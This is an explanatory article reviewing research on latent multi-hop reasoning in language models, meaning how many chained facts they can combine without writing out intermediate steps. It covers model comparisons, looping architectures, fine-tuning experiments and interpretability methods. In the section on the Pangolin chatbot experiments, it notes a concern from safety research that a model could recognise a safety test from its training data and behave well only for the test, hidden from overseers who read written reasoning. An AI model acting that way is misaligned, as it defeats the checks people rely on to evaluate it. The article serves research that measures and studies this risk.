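Astra was at least as accurate as Sol on all 24 prompts. Both models were also given a puzzle about a physicist whose first name begins with the same three letters as a grain. Even when the prompt identified the grain only by a country's national drink, and the country only by its flag, Astra solved the puzzle every time and Sol solved it 5% of the time.

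Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four to five hops when at least one of the facts is fairly rare, and Sol's at two to three. The exact numbers are uncertain, and Subramani says the hop counts on the published charts may be too low by one.

Subramani is confident that Astra wasn't writing out its reasoning, because it reported no reasoning tokens and failed on the hardest questions. Astra is also unlikely to have memorised the answers, since Subramani made up many of the questions. But a model can sometimes skip steps by guessing. Most surnames have four to eight letters, which leaves so few likely elements that a guess could be right perhaps one time in five. Astra's 20% on the longest version is therefore weak evidence that it completed all six steps. Its scores of 62% and 70% on two shorter versions are harder to explain by guessing, especially as Sol almost never got those versions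 right.

The large number of runs also provides little evidence about how well a model answers questions of a given length, because running one question 50 times mainly measures how reliably the model answers that question. Subramani calls the study unsystematic and suggests that someone add error bars and more models. The study shows that Astra can answer some long questions directly, but estimating how often would require hundreds of different questions, like Greenblatt's.

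Astra also failed completely on at least one task. The prompt gave an encoded phrase and its meaning, then asked what another encoded message meant. Neither model ever decoded the message directly. A person would work out the rule from the phrase, then apply it to the message, writing down the answer letter by letter.

### Did looping cause the jump?

Looped models, also called recurrent-depth models, repeat their layers before producing a token. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025), Geiping, McLeish and colleagues describe one that can repeat a block of layers any number of times when answering.

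Looping could help with two-hop questions in particular, because it lets a model use the second fact even when that fact is stored in earlier layers than the first. After identifying Lennon, a looped model can go through those layers again and retrieve his spouse without writing an intermediate step.

Fortune (2026), citing The Information, reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in Astra. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues objected that the report was causing undue alarm and said the company had limited its use of the method. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes a statement in which Pachocki put the depth of the company's leading models, including Astra, "within a factor of two of GPT-4". The essay's guess is that Astra runs three or four loops. The number of loops varies widely among published models. Geiping and colleagues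 trained theirs with up to 32, while Loopie, the largest model on record, uses two.

Subramani suspects that looping explains much of Astra's improvement, even if it adds little depth, because it gives the network several chances to retrieve facts from its early layers. Looping can also carry more information from one loop to the next than a single token can hold. Subramani does not accept greater intelligence as an explanation, since some specific mechanism must let the model do more lookups in sequence.

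The machine-learning writer Raschka is sceptical that looping is special. Like extra loops, extra layers add computation before the next token, and a larger ordinary model could also need fewer written steps. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) credits better pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast collection of text, with making models much smarter even when they do not reason in words.

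A factor of two in depth might still matter a lot. Before Astra, Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measured how long the tasks that models could complete 50% of the time without a chain of thought would take a person. For GPT-5.5, this was about three minutes, and it had doubled roughly every year since 2019. Subramani mentions early indications of about 30 minutes for Astra, which would be more than three doublings at once.

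According to the essay on Astra's architecture, the same research found that having 1.3 times as many layers was associated with a doubling of task length. If that held for Astra, doubling the depth would make the tasks about six times as long. But the researchers were not confident in the figure of 1.3, and Pachocki's comparison was with GPT-4, not Sol. The essay also says loops would probably help less than additional layers. The calculation therefore shows only that a modest increase in depth could have a large effect.

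The evidence cannot settle the dispute, because Astra and Sol differ in more than their architecture. OpenAI could test the effect of looping by running Astra with different numbers of loops on the same questions, or by training two otherwise similar models, one with loops and one without. If accuracy on four-step questions fell sharply with fewer loops while accuracy on single facts stayed the same, looping would be the likely cause.

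### How many hops still need a written step

On two-hop questions, the benefit of stating the intermediate step now depends heavily on the model. If we take 96.8% as the score with written reasoning, stating the step on Greenblatt's questions raised accuracy by about 87 points for GPT-4, 66 for Opus 4 with filler, and 37 for Gemini 3 Pro with filler. For Gemini, the benefit rose to about 63 points on three-hop questions, and on four-hop questions it accounted for nearly all of the model's accuracy. On SOCRATES, the benefit for GPT-4o was 85 points, but almost all of that came from questions about years.

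Astra always answered the three-step question about Belgrade correctly, so stating an intermediate step could not have improved its accuracy. Stating a step could have added at most 30 points on the four-step version, 38 on the five-step version and 80 on the six-step version. The actual gains are unknown because Subramani compared direct answers from two models and did not measure how well either did with written reasoning.

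The number of hops at which a model needs to write down an intermediate step has therefore risen from two to about four in the strongest model tested, at least on a few questions. It also depends on the facts involved. GPT-4o could already find the anthem of a university's country without naming the country, while Astra still missed three in ten questions about the airport of a capital on the Danube. All these tests use facts that the models learned in pretraining, from texts that may state each fact many times and in many forms. Balesni and colleagues found that models are much worse at combining facts they learn from fine-tuning on separate documents.

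## Facts taught by fine-tuning: naming the entity and its attribute

Tests on real-world facts always leave some doubt about what a model has memorised. Yang and colleagues searched billions of documents for shortcuts, but they could not search all of GPT-4o's training data. Researchers can remove this doubt by inventing the facts. Suppose a model is fine-tuned on one text that says Russ is married to Hay and a separate text that says Hay was born in a city called Showing. No text states where Russ's spouse was born, so the model can answer that question correctly only by combining the two facts or guessing.

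The researcher also controls how often the model sees each fact, in what wording, and whether the training data include examples of a stated step. Experiments that use this method seem to have conflicting results. In the first, from 2023, prompts that led models to state a step gave no significant advantage. In later ones, stating the step raised accuracy from chance level to a high level.

### A chatbot that answers in German

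In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model can act on a description it has seen only in training. They invented seven chatbots, each with its own task. For example, Pangolin answers in German, Aardvark gives a country's international calling code, and Raccoon gives the opposite of an adjective. They fine-tuned GPT-3 and Meta's early LLaMA-1 models on descriptions of the chatbots. Then, in a prompt that didn't mention German, they asked how Pangolin would reply to a question such as "What's the weather like today?"

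The natural step to state here is the chatbot's attribute, for example that Pangolin must answer in German. But the researchers mainly wanted to know whether models could use the attribute without stating it. They worried that a future model might recognise a safety test from its training data and behave well only for the test. If the model had to write down that thought first, its overseers could read it.

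Accuracy depended heavily on whether the wording of the training data varied. When Berglund and colleagues trained the 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on 300 copies of a single sentence about each chatbot, it scored at most 6%. It had scored 2% before the training, and they attribute the difference to noise in the grading. When they used 300 different paraphrases instead, the model scored 17%.

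They also added demonstrations for three more chatbots, with 50 examples for each, all containing a thought. In one, a user asks a chatbot called Oryx how it is, and the thought "I am Oryx, so I must respond in French" comes before the reply, "Bien". None of the demonstrations included the tested tasks. With both paraphrases and demonstrations, GPT-3 scored 37% on a plain prompt.

For each task, the researchers read ten replies to each plain prompt and found no stated steps, so the model did not get this higher score by writing thoughts. Training on examples with a stated step therefore improved the direct answers, although the thoughts themselves may have contributed nothing. The researchers varied the number of demonstrations but didn't compare demonstrations with and without thoughts.

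### Thinking prompts and plain prompts

Berglund and colleagues compared five prompts to see whether a stated step helped when the model answered. The table gives average accuracy over the seven tasks for the largest GPT-3 model and a smaller one.

| What the prompt looks like | Does it lead to a stated step? | GPT-3 175B (%) | GPT-3 6.7B (%) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| The format of the demonstrations, with a thought before the reply | Sometimes | 42 | 20 |
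| A request to say how Pangolin would respond to a user | Sometimes | 34 | 19 |
| A sentence saying that Pangolin is given the question, then its name and a colon | No | 37 | 29 |
| The question with the label "Input", then Pangolin's name and a colon | No | 29 | 16 |
| A line of Python code that calls a function named Pangolin | No | 19 | 7 |

With the first prompt, the model could write "As a German-speaking model, I must respond in German" and then reply in German that it was sunny. This prompt gave the largest model its best score, but that was only 5 points above the best plain prompt, and for the smaller model it was 9 points worse. The researchers found no significant advantage for prompts that sometimes led the model to state an intermediate step.

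These figures don't show precisely how much a stated step helps. Neither of the two best plain prompts leads to a stated step, yet their scores differ by 8 points for the largest model, so wording alone can have a bigger effect than the 5-point gain. Depending on which prompts we compare, the step appears to do anything from lowering the score by 3 points to raising it by 23. The first prompt also had an advantage because it matched the training examples.

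In a harder version, the prompt gave an alias instead of the chatbot's name. Some training documents said that a company called Latent had released Pangolin, and others said that Pangolin answers in German, but none linked Latent to German. To answer as "Latent's AI assistant", the model had to combine the two facts. The demonstrations now included thoughts that went from an alias to a name to a language. Even so, the best score was 9%, by LLaMA-1 with 13 billion parameters.

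Most tasks in this version scored close to zero whether or not the prompt encouraged an intermediate step. The exception was answering in German, which GPT-3 models did on most questions with the plain "Input" prompt. On the easier version, where the prompt included the chatbot's name, the largest GPT-3 model almost never answered in German when given the other main plain prompt. The training data differed between the two versions, but a task whose scores vary this much between set-ups is a poor basis for detecting a small effect.

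A last experiment shows that a stored description can influence a model that has no chance to state it. The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA-1 with 7 billion parameters on the descriptions, this time with no thoughts in the demonstrations. They then used reinforcement learning to reward positive film reviews, with a reward about ten times as large for writing in German. The model learned to earn the larger reward and soon wrote 88% of its reviews in German. A model trained without the descriptions of Pangolin never learned to do so. Reinforcement learning can amplify a behaviour that is rare at first, so the result doesn't show that the model could reliably act on the description before this training.

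### Russ, Hay and Showing

Balesni and two colleagues, all of whom had also worked on the chatbot experiment, invented 693 triplets of a person, the person's spouse and the spouse's city of birth, such as Russ, Hay and Showing. The model must say where the person's spouse was born, and the intermediate step to state is just the spouse's name.

The researchers put each single fact in a separate training document. For 450 of the triplets, the training data also contained the two-hop question, once with a direct answer and once with a worked one. For the other 243, it contained only the single facts, and the researchers saved the two-hop questions for the test. With 30 paraphrases of each question and answer, the training data had 450 × 4 × 30 + 243 × 2 × 30 = 68,580 question-answer pairs. A model could learn from many examples how to combine facts about a marriage and a birthplace, but the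 training data never included the combined answer for any couple in the test.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. All four models recalled the single facts almost perfectly. On the new two-hop questions, they were highly accurate when they stated the spouse first but at chance when they answered directly. GPT-4o gained less from stating the spouse than GPT-4o mini did, and the researchers suspect that OpenAI's fine-tuning service teaches GPT-4o new facts less well.

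A model could get every answer wrong and still give the right city a higher probability than chance. The researchers found no sign of this when Llama and Qwen answered directly. Both models gave the correct answers about the same probability as answers shuffled at random between the questions.

This is the clearest evidence that stating an inference can raise accuracy. The models knew both facts, could not have memorised the answer, and had seen as many direct answers as worked ones.

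### Attempts to make direct answers work

If a model fails to answer two-hop questions directly only because it stores the facts in the wrong order across its layers, storing them in the right order should fix the problem. Balesni and colleagues trained Llama on marriages by updating only the lower layers, then on birthplaces by updating only the middle layers, and finally on two-hop questions by updating all layers. They ran this sequence twice so that later stages would not erase what the model had learned in earlier ones. Accuracy stayed at chance when the model answered directly, and it fell on single facts and on two-hop questions where the model stated the intermediate step.

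They next tried to train the missing inference directly. They trained the tenth of Llama's 32 layers to represent the spouse's name at the point where the question finishes describing the spouse, and tried two ways of measuring whether it did. The network learned to do this for the couples in its two-hop training questions, but not for new couples, and its direct answers did not improve. A direct answer also requires later layers to use the name, which this training did nothing to ensure.

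Direct answers improved when the researchers put Russ's marriage and Hay's birthplace in the same training document, and Llama could then answer some of the two-hop questions. It could also answer some directly without fine-tuning when the prompt contained the two facts, mixed with facts about ten other couples.

The same-document result may not involve two hops. A model that reads "Russ" and, a sentence later, "Showing" can learn to connect them directly. Adding a sentence about the couple's height and hobbies between the two facts made little difference. Adding facts about three other couples lowered accuracy, and adding facts about ten lowered it to chance, though the model still gave the right city a higher probability than a random city. Real documents usually contain a lot of text between related facts, which suggests that having both facts in the same document often helps only a little.

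The other exception is harder to explain as a shortcut. The researchers taught Llama invented facts about invented people, such as that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. They then asked two-hop questions that combined an invented fact with one the model had learned in pretraining, such as who created Nadia's favourite programming language. The tests covered 17 sets of invented facts and 63 types of question. Llama recalled the invented facts more than 99% of the time and the real ones about 65% of the time, and it answered roughly 20% of the two-hop questions directly.

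Llama could recall only about 65% of the second facts, so stating the step could not have raised its score much beyond that. Without the step, it already answered nearly a third of the questions it could have answered with it, which left a possible gain of about 45 points. The gain from a stated step therefore depends on how the model learned the facts, even when it can recall each of them. The reason is still uncertain. One suggestion is that fine-tuning teaches the network to produce "Hay" as an answer in a form it cannot use to look up another fact.

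Invented facts may therefore make direct answers look less accurate than they are in ordinary use. Hay appears in only two facts and one possible two-hop question, whereas pretraining texts mention John Lennon in many contexts. Balesni and colleagues warn that failures in an artificial set-up can mislead as much as successes that come from memorised answers.

### Removing the worked answers from the training data

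The training data in the main experiment included 13,500 worked answers that stated the spouse, and the prompt included 20 examples. To test how much the training examples mattered, Balesni and colleagues retrained Llama on two reduced datasets. One had the single facts and the direct two-hop answers, and the other had only the single facts.

Llama learned the single facts about as well as before, but when reasoning step by step, it did much worse than the model trained on worked answers. Direct answers were still no more accurate than chance with every version of the data.

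Llama therefore needed to learn both facts and see examples of the intermediate step to benefit fully from stating it, at least for facts learned from short fine-tuning texts in a fixed style. This result comes from one small model. Training on tens of thousands of one-line answers may also have made the model worse at reasoning in general, perhaps by making it more likely to give one-line answers.

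### Even months and lucky majors

A model may need to state an intermediate step even when a question involves only one stored fact. To decide whether Joe Biden was born in an even year, for example, the model has to recall 1942 and then classify it as even or odd. In an earlier part of *Physics of Language Models* (2023), Allen-Zhu and Li tested this using invented people whose attributes the model had learned almost perfectly.

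The researchers trained small 12-layer transformers from scratch on invented biographies of 100,000 people, with five differently worded versions of each, so the models learned the facts in pretraining rather than fine-tuning. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on questions about some of these people and tested them on questions about others. The questions were about either birth months or university majors, and each major had an arbitrary "luckiness" rank from 0 to 99.

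In half of the fine-tuning examples, the answer began with the relevant attributes. When asked whether Anya was born in a later month than Sabrina, for example, the model would first write "October; September" and then "No". (The published "No" doesn't match the months, which appears to be a mistake.) The table shows how the same models did with and without stating the attributes first, after fine-tuning on questions about 10,000 or 50,000 people.

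| Question | Guessing (%) | 10,000 people: direct / stated (%) | 50,000 people: direct / stated (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Was the person born in an even month? | 50.0 | 80.3 / 94.2 | 97.5 / 99.5 |
| Was one person born in a later month than another? | 54.2 | 67.0 / 87.7 | 86.7 / 99.0 |
| What is the rank of the person's major, modulo 5? | 20.0 | 24.1 / 86.4 | 34.2 / 99.3 |
| Is one person's major luckier than another's? | 50.5 | 54.1 / 88.8 | 55.0 / 99.6 |
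| How far apart are the ranks of the two majors? | 1.0 | 1.1 / 21.6 | 1.2 / 98.4 |

With enough training, the models could tell whether a month was even without stating an intermediate step. But they needed tens of thousands of examples, while a person needs only twelve to learn which months are even. The models barely learned to compare majors without a stated step. In a larger version of the experiment, their accuracy on this comparison was still close to guessing after 2.5 million training examples.

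Training models to state the attribute did little to improve their direct answers. Models trained with the attribute stated in half of the examples were usually less than 5 points better at answering directly than models trained only on direct answers. Further training in recalling each attribute did not help much either. Putting dots before the answer made no noticeable difference.

The benefit depended on stating the right attribute. After training on 10,000 people, the models wrote the correct birth month 91.0% of the time. If they always classified the month correctly when they wrote the right one, and guessed when they wrote a wrong one, they would score 91.0 + 9.0 × 0.5 = 95.5%. They actually scored 94.2%.

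The last row of the table is an exception. After training on 10,000 people, the models stated each major correctly 82.5% of the time, so they should have had both majors right about 68% of the time (0.825 × 0.825). But they gave the right difference in rank only 21.6% of the time, because they had not yet learned to subtract the majors' arbitrary ranks, which involves 10,000 ordered pairs. With more training they scored 98.4%. Stating a step gives the model the input for the next operation, but it doesn't help if the model can't perform that operation.

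### Facts in an inconvenient order

Sometimes the step that helps is stating the part of a fact that usually comes first, rather than an inference. Allen-Zhu and Li found that a model could give Anya's full date of birth but struggle to give the year alone. Dates in the biographies were in the American style, with the year last, so the model had always seen the month and day immediately before the year. Likewise, when the biographies always named a person's employer before the employer's city, models answered well if they had to give the company first and poorly if the city had to come first.

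Identifying a person from their attributes was even harder. Given a date of birth, city, university, major, employer and place of work, models almost never produced even the person's first name unless the training texts had put the attributes before the name. Restating one of these attributes would not help, because the model has no stored connection from the attribute to the person.

Stating an intermediate step can help if it leads to a connection the model has learned. GPT-4 could find the Bible verse before a given one by writing the verse's number, subtracting one, and recalling the text for that number. It had no such method for *Pride and Prejudice*, where it produced the next sentence 65.9% of the time but the previous one only 0.8%.

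Allen-Zhu and Li also tested GPT-4 on about 5,000 real people from Wikipedia. It gave the correct date of birth 99% of the time. But when it had to answer which of two people was older without first writing out their dates, it was right only 71.1% of the time for people born between 1900 and 1950, and 52.3% of the time for people born between 1900 and 1910. In their examples, GPT-4 answered correctly once it wrote out the dates.

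They thought this suggested that the limitation might be inherent to such models and hard to overcome by making them larger. Newer results make that less likely, at least for common facts. In Greenblatt's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro added two recalled numbers directly with more than 85% accuracy, and adding numbers is at least as hard as comparing them. Those models may still need far more training examples than a person would to learn an operation on stored facts.

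### Why the chatbot test found so little

The small effect in the chatbot test and the large one with invented couples come from experiments that differ in almost every respect.

| | Chatbots (Berglund and colleagues) | Couples (Balesni and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-3 and LLaMA-1, not trained to follow instructions | Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o |
| Stated step | The chatbot's task | The name of the spouse |
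| What remains to do | Perform the task | Recall the spouse's birthplace |
| Worked examples in training | 150, covering three other tasks | 13,500, covering 450 other couples |
| How often models stated the step | Sometimes | In the step-by-step condition, on instruction |
| Direct answers | 37% on the main plain prompt | Chance |
| With a stated step | 42% on the best prompt | High accuracy |

One explanation is that the older models were too weak to use a stated step. Berglund and colleagues also tested the models with the task description in the prompt, which helps check this because a model that writes "I must respond in German" adds much the same information to its context. Small models did poorly even with the description, so they could not have gained much by writing it themselves. The description raised accuracy further above the score from memory for the largest GPT-3 model than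 for the 6.7-billion-parameter version, so the largest model should have had something to gain. This comparison may overstate the possible gain, though, because those prompts also contained examples of how to follow instructions.

Model size alone cannot explain the difference. Llama 3 8B has less than a twentieth of the parameters of the largest GPT-3 model, and Allen-Zhu and Li's networks were much smaller than that, yet both became far more accurate when they stated the intermediate step. Both had extensive training on that step and on the operation that follows it.

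The models in the chatbot test also didn't always write a thought before answering, which lowers its measured effect. Suppose GPT-3 gets 37% of its replies right without a thought and 80% with one. If it writes a thought in one reply out of ten, its overall score is 0.9 × 37 + 0.1 × 80 = 41.3%, close to the 42% it achieved, even though each thought raises the chance of a correct reply by 43 points. GPT-3 would also score 42% if it always wrote a thought and this raised its accuracy by only 5 points. We would need separate scores for replies with and without a thought to tell these cases apart.

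Another part of the explanation is that recalling a description was much easier than acting on it. Even the smallest GPT-3 model learned to recall the chatbots' descriptions about as well as the largest, but it scored only 10% on the tasks themselves with the main plain prompt. Writing out a remembered description before answering helps little if the model cannot reliably follow an instruction such as "answer incorrectly". The networks that could name two majors but could not subtract their ranks had the same problem.

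The average over seven tasks also doesn't show where a step could have helped. On the main plain prompt, the largest GPT-3 model always repeated a fixed phrase correctly, and it gave about 70% of the antonyms and 60% of the calling codes. It almost never answered in German or gave a wrong answer on purpose. Because the fixed-phrase score was already perfect, a step could only improve the other six. Berglund and colleagues report scores by task only for this prompt, so it is unclear whether the thinking prompt helped on some tasks and hurt on others.

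The two results are therefore compatible. In the chatbot test, prompts that sometimes led an older model to state an attribute did not reliably help it act on that attribute, but the test does not rule out that a correct attribute has an effect once the model writes it. The gain was most likely small because the models wrote the step inconsistently and had too little practice acting on it. The available scores do not show how much each of these contributed.

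### Repeating the test with newer models

An early follow-up, *Some quick follow up experiments to taken out of context*, repeated the chatbot test with davinci-002, a later OpenAI model, and got basically the same results as with the original GPT-3. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 gave disappointing results. The author mainly wanted direct answers, but GPT-3.5 had a strong tendency to write out its reasoning anyway, which made the condition without a stated step the harder one to produce.

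Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, reversed the test. They taught GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini about three chatbots: Pangolin; Albatross, which gives only wrong yes-or-no answers; and a new one, Axolotl, which prefers words that begin with vowels. Then they showed the models a conversation in one of these styles and asked for the speaker's name and behaviour. Both models struggled to give the right name, except that GPT-4o could identify Pangolin from replies in German. They were better at describing the behaviour. The question asked for the name first, and a model that described the behaviour first might have done better, but Imran and colleagues did not compare the two orders.

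*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes two other follow-up studies. One found that models can work out a concept from partial clues spread over many training examples. The other found that models trained to make risky choices can report that they are risky. Both are further from the original question because they concern what a model can infer from its training data, not whether writing the inference down improves its answers.

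The closest modern comparison uses computer programs in place of chatbots. *Programming by Backprop* (Cook, Sapora and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen3 models and GPT-4o on short, invented Python functions in two stages. In the first, the models saw the code of 100 functions with examples of each function's output for particular numbers. In the second, they saw only the code of 100 new functions. The models were then tested on applying one of these new functions to a number, given the function's name but not its code.

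Models were clearly more accurate when they wrote out the intermediate operations than when they answered directly, although the larger models had some success with direct answers. When a question required applying two separately learned functions in a row, the smaller models failed completely without written steps, and only GPT-4o sometimes succeeded.

Models trained on the code of the new functions could do little or nothing with them unless they had also gone through the first training stage. With both stages, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reached 37%. This supports the view that the GPT-3 models had too little training in turning a stored description into behaviour. Like Berglund and colleagues, Cook and colleagues found that the training data had to introduce each instruction in varied wording.

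The written steps in this experiment, however, helped the model both recall the function and calculate its output, and the help with calculation raises accuracy even when the function is in the prompt. A test with Pangolin would isolate the effect on recall, because answering in German requires no calculation. One could fine-tune a current model on the original descriptions and begin half of its replies with "Pangolin answers in German", leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged. Every reply in that half would then contain the correct step, which the 2023 prompts could not guarantee.

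## Inside the network: how the intermediate entity is found and used

Accuracy scores don't show why Llama 3 8B could not directly answer where Russ's spouse was born. The network may have failed to find the spouse, Hay, or it may have found Hay and then failed to look up the birthplace. Researchers tell these cases apart by examining and altering the numbers inside the network while it processes a question.

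### The logit lens and patching

A token's internal state at a given layer is the list of numbers that represents it there. Normally the network converts only the state after the last layer into a prediction. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies this final conversion to a state from a middle layer. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* writes it as

p = softmax(Eᵀ · LayerNorm(h)),

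where h is the internal state, LayerNorm rescales it, E holds one list of numbers for each token the model can write, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. If the state at the end of "the performer of Imagine" gives "John" a high probability at layer 15, the network has probably identified Lennon by then. The lens can miss him, though, because a middle layer may represent Lennon in a different form from the one that makes the model write "John".

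Patching means recording an internal state in one run, inserting it into another and seeing whether the answer changes. Suppose a model is asked for the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", and a researcher replaces its state for the performer with one for Paul McCartney. If the model then names one of McCartney's wives, it must have been using that state to choose the spouse, whereas the lens alone can show only that the information was present.

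The Patchscopes method uses patching to read a state. It inserts the state into a separate prompt, after short example descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung, and the model then describes what the state represents.

### Signs of the bridge entity

Before building SOCRATES, some of the same researchers used the logit lens to look for bridge entities. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) gave LLaMA-2 models 45,595 prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder.

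To test the first hop, they changed the song from "Thriller" to "Superstition" and checked whether the lens gave a higher probability to the first token of Stevie Wonder's name. To test the second hop, they adjusted the internal state to raise that probability and checked whether the model's prediction moved closer to its prediction for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". The table shows how often each test succeeded at the best layer, compared with 50% by chance.

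| LLaMA-2 model | First hop (%) | Second hop (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| 7 billion parameters | 71 | 64 |
| 13 billion | 72 | 65 |
| 70 billion | 78 | 61 |

These rates overstate how often the model makes the hop, because the score can also rise by chance. If the model makes the hop on some prompts and the score is equally likely to rise or fall on the rest, a rate of 78% means it makes the hop on 56% of prompts, and a rate of 61% means it does so on only 22%. The tests also count any increase, however small, whether or not the model's answer is right.

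The larger models did better only on the first hop. Press and colleagues similarly found that larger GPT-3 models recalled more facts but were no better at combining them. Results also depended on the type of question. When a prompt asked for the president of the country with a certain anthem, both tests succeeded more than 80% of the time in all three models. GPT-4o likewise did far better on SOCRATES when the bridge entity was a country.

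### Lookups that finish too late

*Hopping Too Late* compares right and wrong answers to questions like the one about "Imagine". It includes wrong answers only when the model could supply each of the two facts on its own. It tests six models with 6.9 to 70 billion parameters.

For questions such as "Who is the spouse of the performer of 'Imagine'?", Patchscopes found the bridge entity (here, the performer) at the end of the word "Imagine" in 41–78% of cases, depending on the model. In Llama 3 8B, the rate was 46% whether the final answer was right or wrong, so the model had often identified the performer and still named the wrong spouse.

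In Llama 3 8B, the bridge entity first appeared at layer 8.9 of 32 on average when the model answered correctly and at layer 11.9 when it answered wrongly. The researchers concluded that the bridge entity sometimes arrives after the layers that store the second fact, as expected if the model stores the two facts in the wrong order. However, the timing evidence is mixed, because in two of the six models the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier when the answer was wrong.

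A more direct test is back-patching, which takes a state from a later layer, inserts it at an earlier layer in the same position, and lets the network continue from there, so it can use its earlier layers again. Back-patching corrected between 32% and 66% of the wrong answers. But the researchers counted an answer as corrected if any pair of layers worked, and a network with 32 layers has 496 such pairs, so some of the corrections may be due to chance. Using the method in practice would require knowing which pair to choose, and the researchers expect a chain of thought to be far more effective.

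According to *Cross-Loop Query Handoff* (2026), letting lower layers use information from higher ones also improves answers to multi-hop questions. Training with written steps may also help the network find the intermediate entity in an earlier layer. In *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training* (2025), the intermediate result was available at layer 3 in networks trained with written steps and at layer 5 in networks trained without them. Having the result earlier left more layers for the second step.

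### Dallas, Texas, Austin

The clearest example of a successful direct answer comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). Given the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Austin".

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" approximated part of the network with 30 million "features", many of which are active only when the text involves a particular concept, and traced how the features affected one another. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". A shortcut also led from Dallas to Austin without going through Texas.

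The researchers then altered the original model to check this account. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with the California features from a similar question about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". The shortcut was therefore not strong enough to determine the answer by itself.

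This shows that a model can find and use a bridge entity without writing it, but not how often it does. Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose to publish the successes.

### A word to say and an entity to read

Even if the network finds the entity in time, it may represent the entity in a form that the second lookup cannot use. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) argues that fine-tuning causes this problem by storing a new fact as a word to output, while the second lookup needs the internal state that the network has after reading the entity's name.

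Shi fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B on false facts, such as Yulia Lipnitskaya being a citizen of Latvia. The models recalled the new facts 97–100% of the time but correctly answered only about 30% of the two-hop questions that depended on them. When asked for the official language of Lipnitskaya's country, Qwen2.5 answered "Latvia", which is the new intermediate entity rather than a language. After learning that gelato comes from Portugal, it still said that the capital of gelato's country of origin was Rome, an answer based on the old entity, Italy.

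To find where the second lookup gets its input, Shi recorded the internal state of models without fine-tuning after the name in a sentence such as "This is about Japan". Shi then inserted that state into a two-hop question, at the end of the phrase that describes the country. The table gives accuracy at the most effective layers.

| Model | Nothing inserted (%) | State inserted (%) | Entity named in the question (%) |
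|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6 | 20 | 34 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 26 | 33 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4 | 20 | 22 |

With the state inserted, the models scored 60–90% as high as they did when the question named the entity. All the scores are low, partly because Shi did not check whether the models knew the second fact.

The insertion worked in early to middle layers, such as layers 2 to 10 of Qwen2.5's 28, and failed in late ones. In Llama-3-8B it worked up to about layer 10. In the same model, *Hopping Too Late* found the bridge entity at layer 8.9 on average when the answer was right and at layer 11.9 when it was wrong. The cutoff falls between these averages. The two studies use different methods and questions, so this may be a coincidence, but we would expect it if wrong answers often occur because the entity appears too late.

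The second lookup keeps using the entity for many more layers. In Qwen2.5, blocking later words' access to the phrase from layer 24 onwards left 99% of correct answers unchanged. Blocking access from the early layers removed only 40–48% of correct answers across the three models, so more than half didn't depend on access to the entity at that position. The information may have already reached other words, or the models may have used shortcuts.

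### Repairing the bridge

Shi then tried the same insertion on the fine-tuned models. On 213 two-hop questions, written as sentences to complete, it raised Qwen2.5's accuracy from 21–28%, depending on the fine-tuning method, to 54–55%. Llama-3 reached 35–45% and Qwen3 reached 45–51%. Inserting the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20%. The models could therefore already do the second lookup when given the entity in the right form.

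In models without fine-tuning, inserting the new entity led to the matching answer 57–68% of the time. With nothing inserted, the same models correctly answered only 43–51% of the original, true versions of the questions. Facts learned in pretraining can also be in the wrong form. On 758 questions about people who wrote real works, such as where the author died, inserting the author's state raised Qwen2.5's accuracy from 27% to 39%.

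A permanent repair has to change the training. Shi's method, LEGIBLE, adds a penalty to ordinary fine-tuning:

penalty = ‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²

Here h is the state at the end of a phrase such as "the country of citizenship of Yulia Lipnitskaya", and e is the state the original model has after reading "Latvia". Training moves h towards e and penalizes changes to the states for other people.

With LEGIBLE, the three models answered 62–71% of the 213 questions correctly, up from 30% with ordinary fine-tuning. They had scored only 51–54% on the true versions. These scores count replies that name the bridge entity along the way as correct, so some answers contain a stated step. Under a stricter score that rejects those replies, LEGIBLE reached 45–53%, compared with 11–21% for ordinary fine-tuning.

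Shi also tested LEGIBLE on the questions from Balesni and colleagues that combine an invented fact with a real one. It raised Llama's accuracy from 17% to 49%, compared with 67% when the question named the real entity. But after LEGIBLE training, Qwen2.5 lost about a third of its correct answers to questions about the same relation for other people or things, though it lost more after ordinary fine-tuning.

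These results help explain why Balesni and colleagues failed when they trained a middle layer to represent the spouse's name. One of their methods pulled the state towards the form used for writing a word, and the other towards the form in which a word enters the first layer. When Shi used those forms as targets instead of the state after reading, accuracy was 22–27%, lower than with ordinary fine-tuning.

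### Second facts that the upper layers never learned

LEGIBLE relies on the second fact coming from pretraining, but in the main experiment with Russ and Hay, the model learned both facts by fine-tuning. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* identifies another obstacle that probably applies to that experiment.

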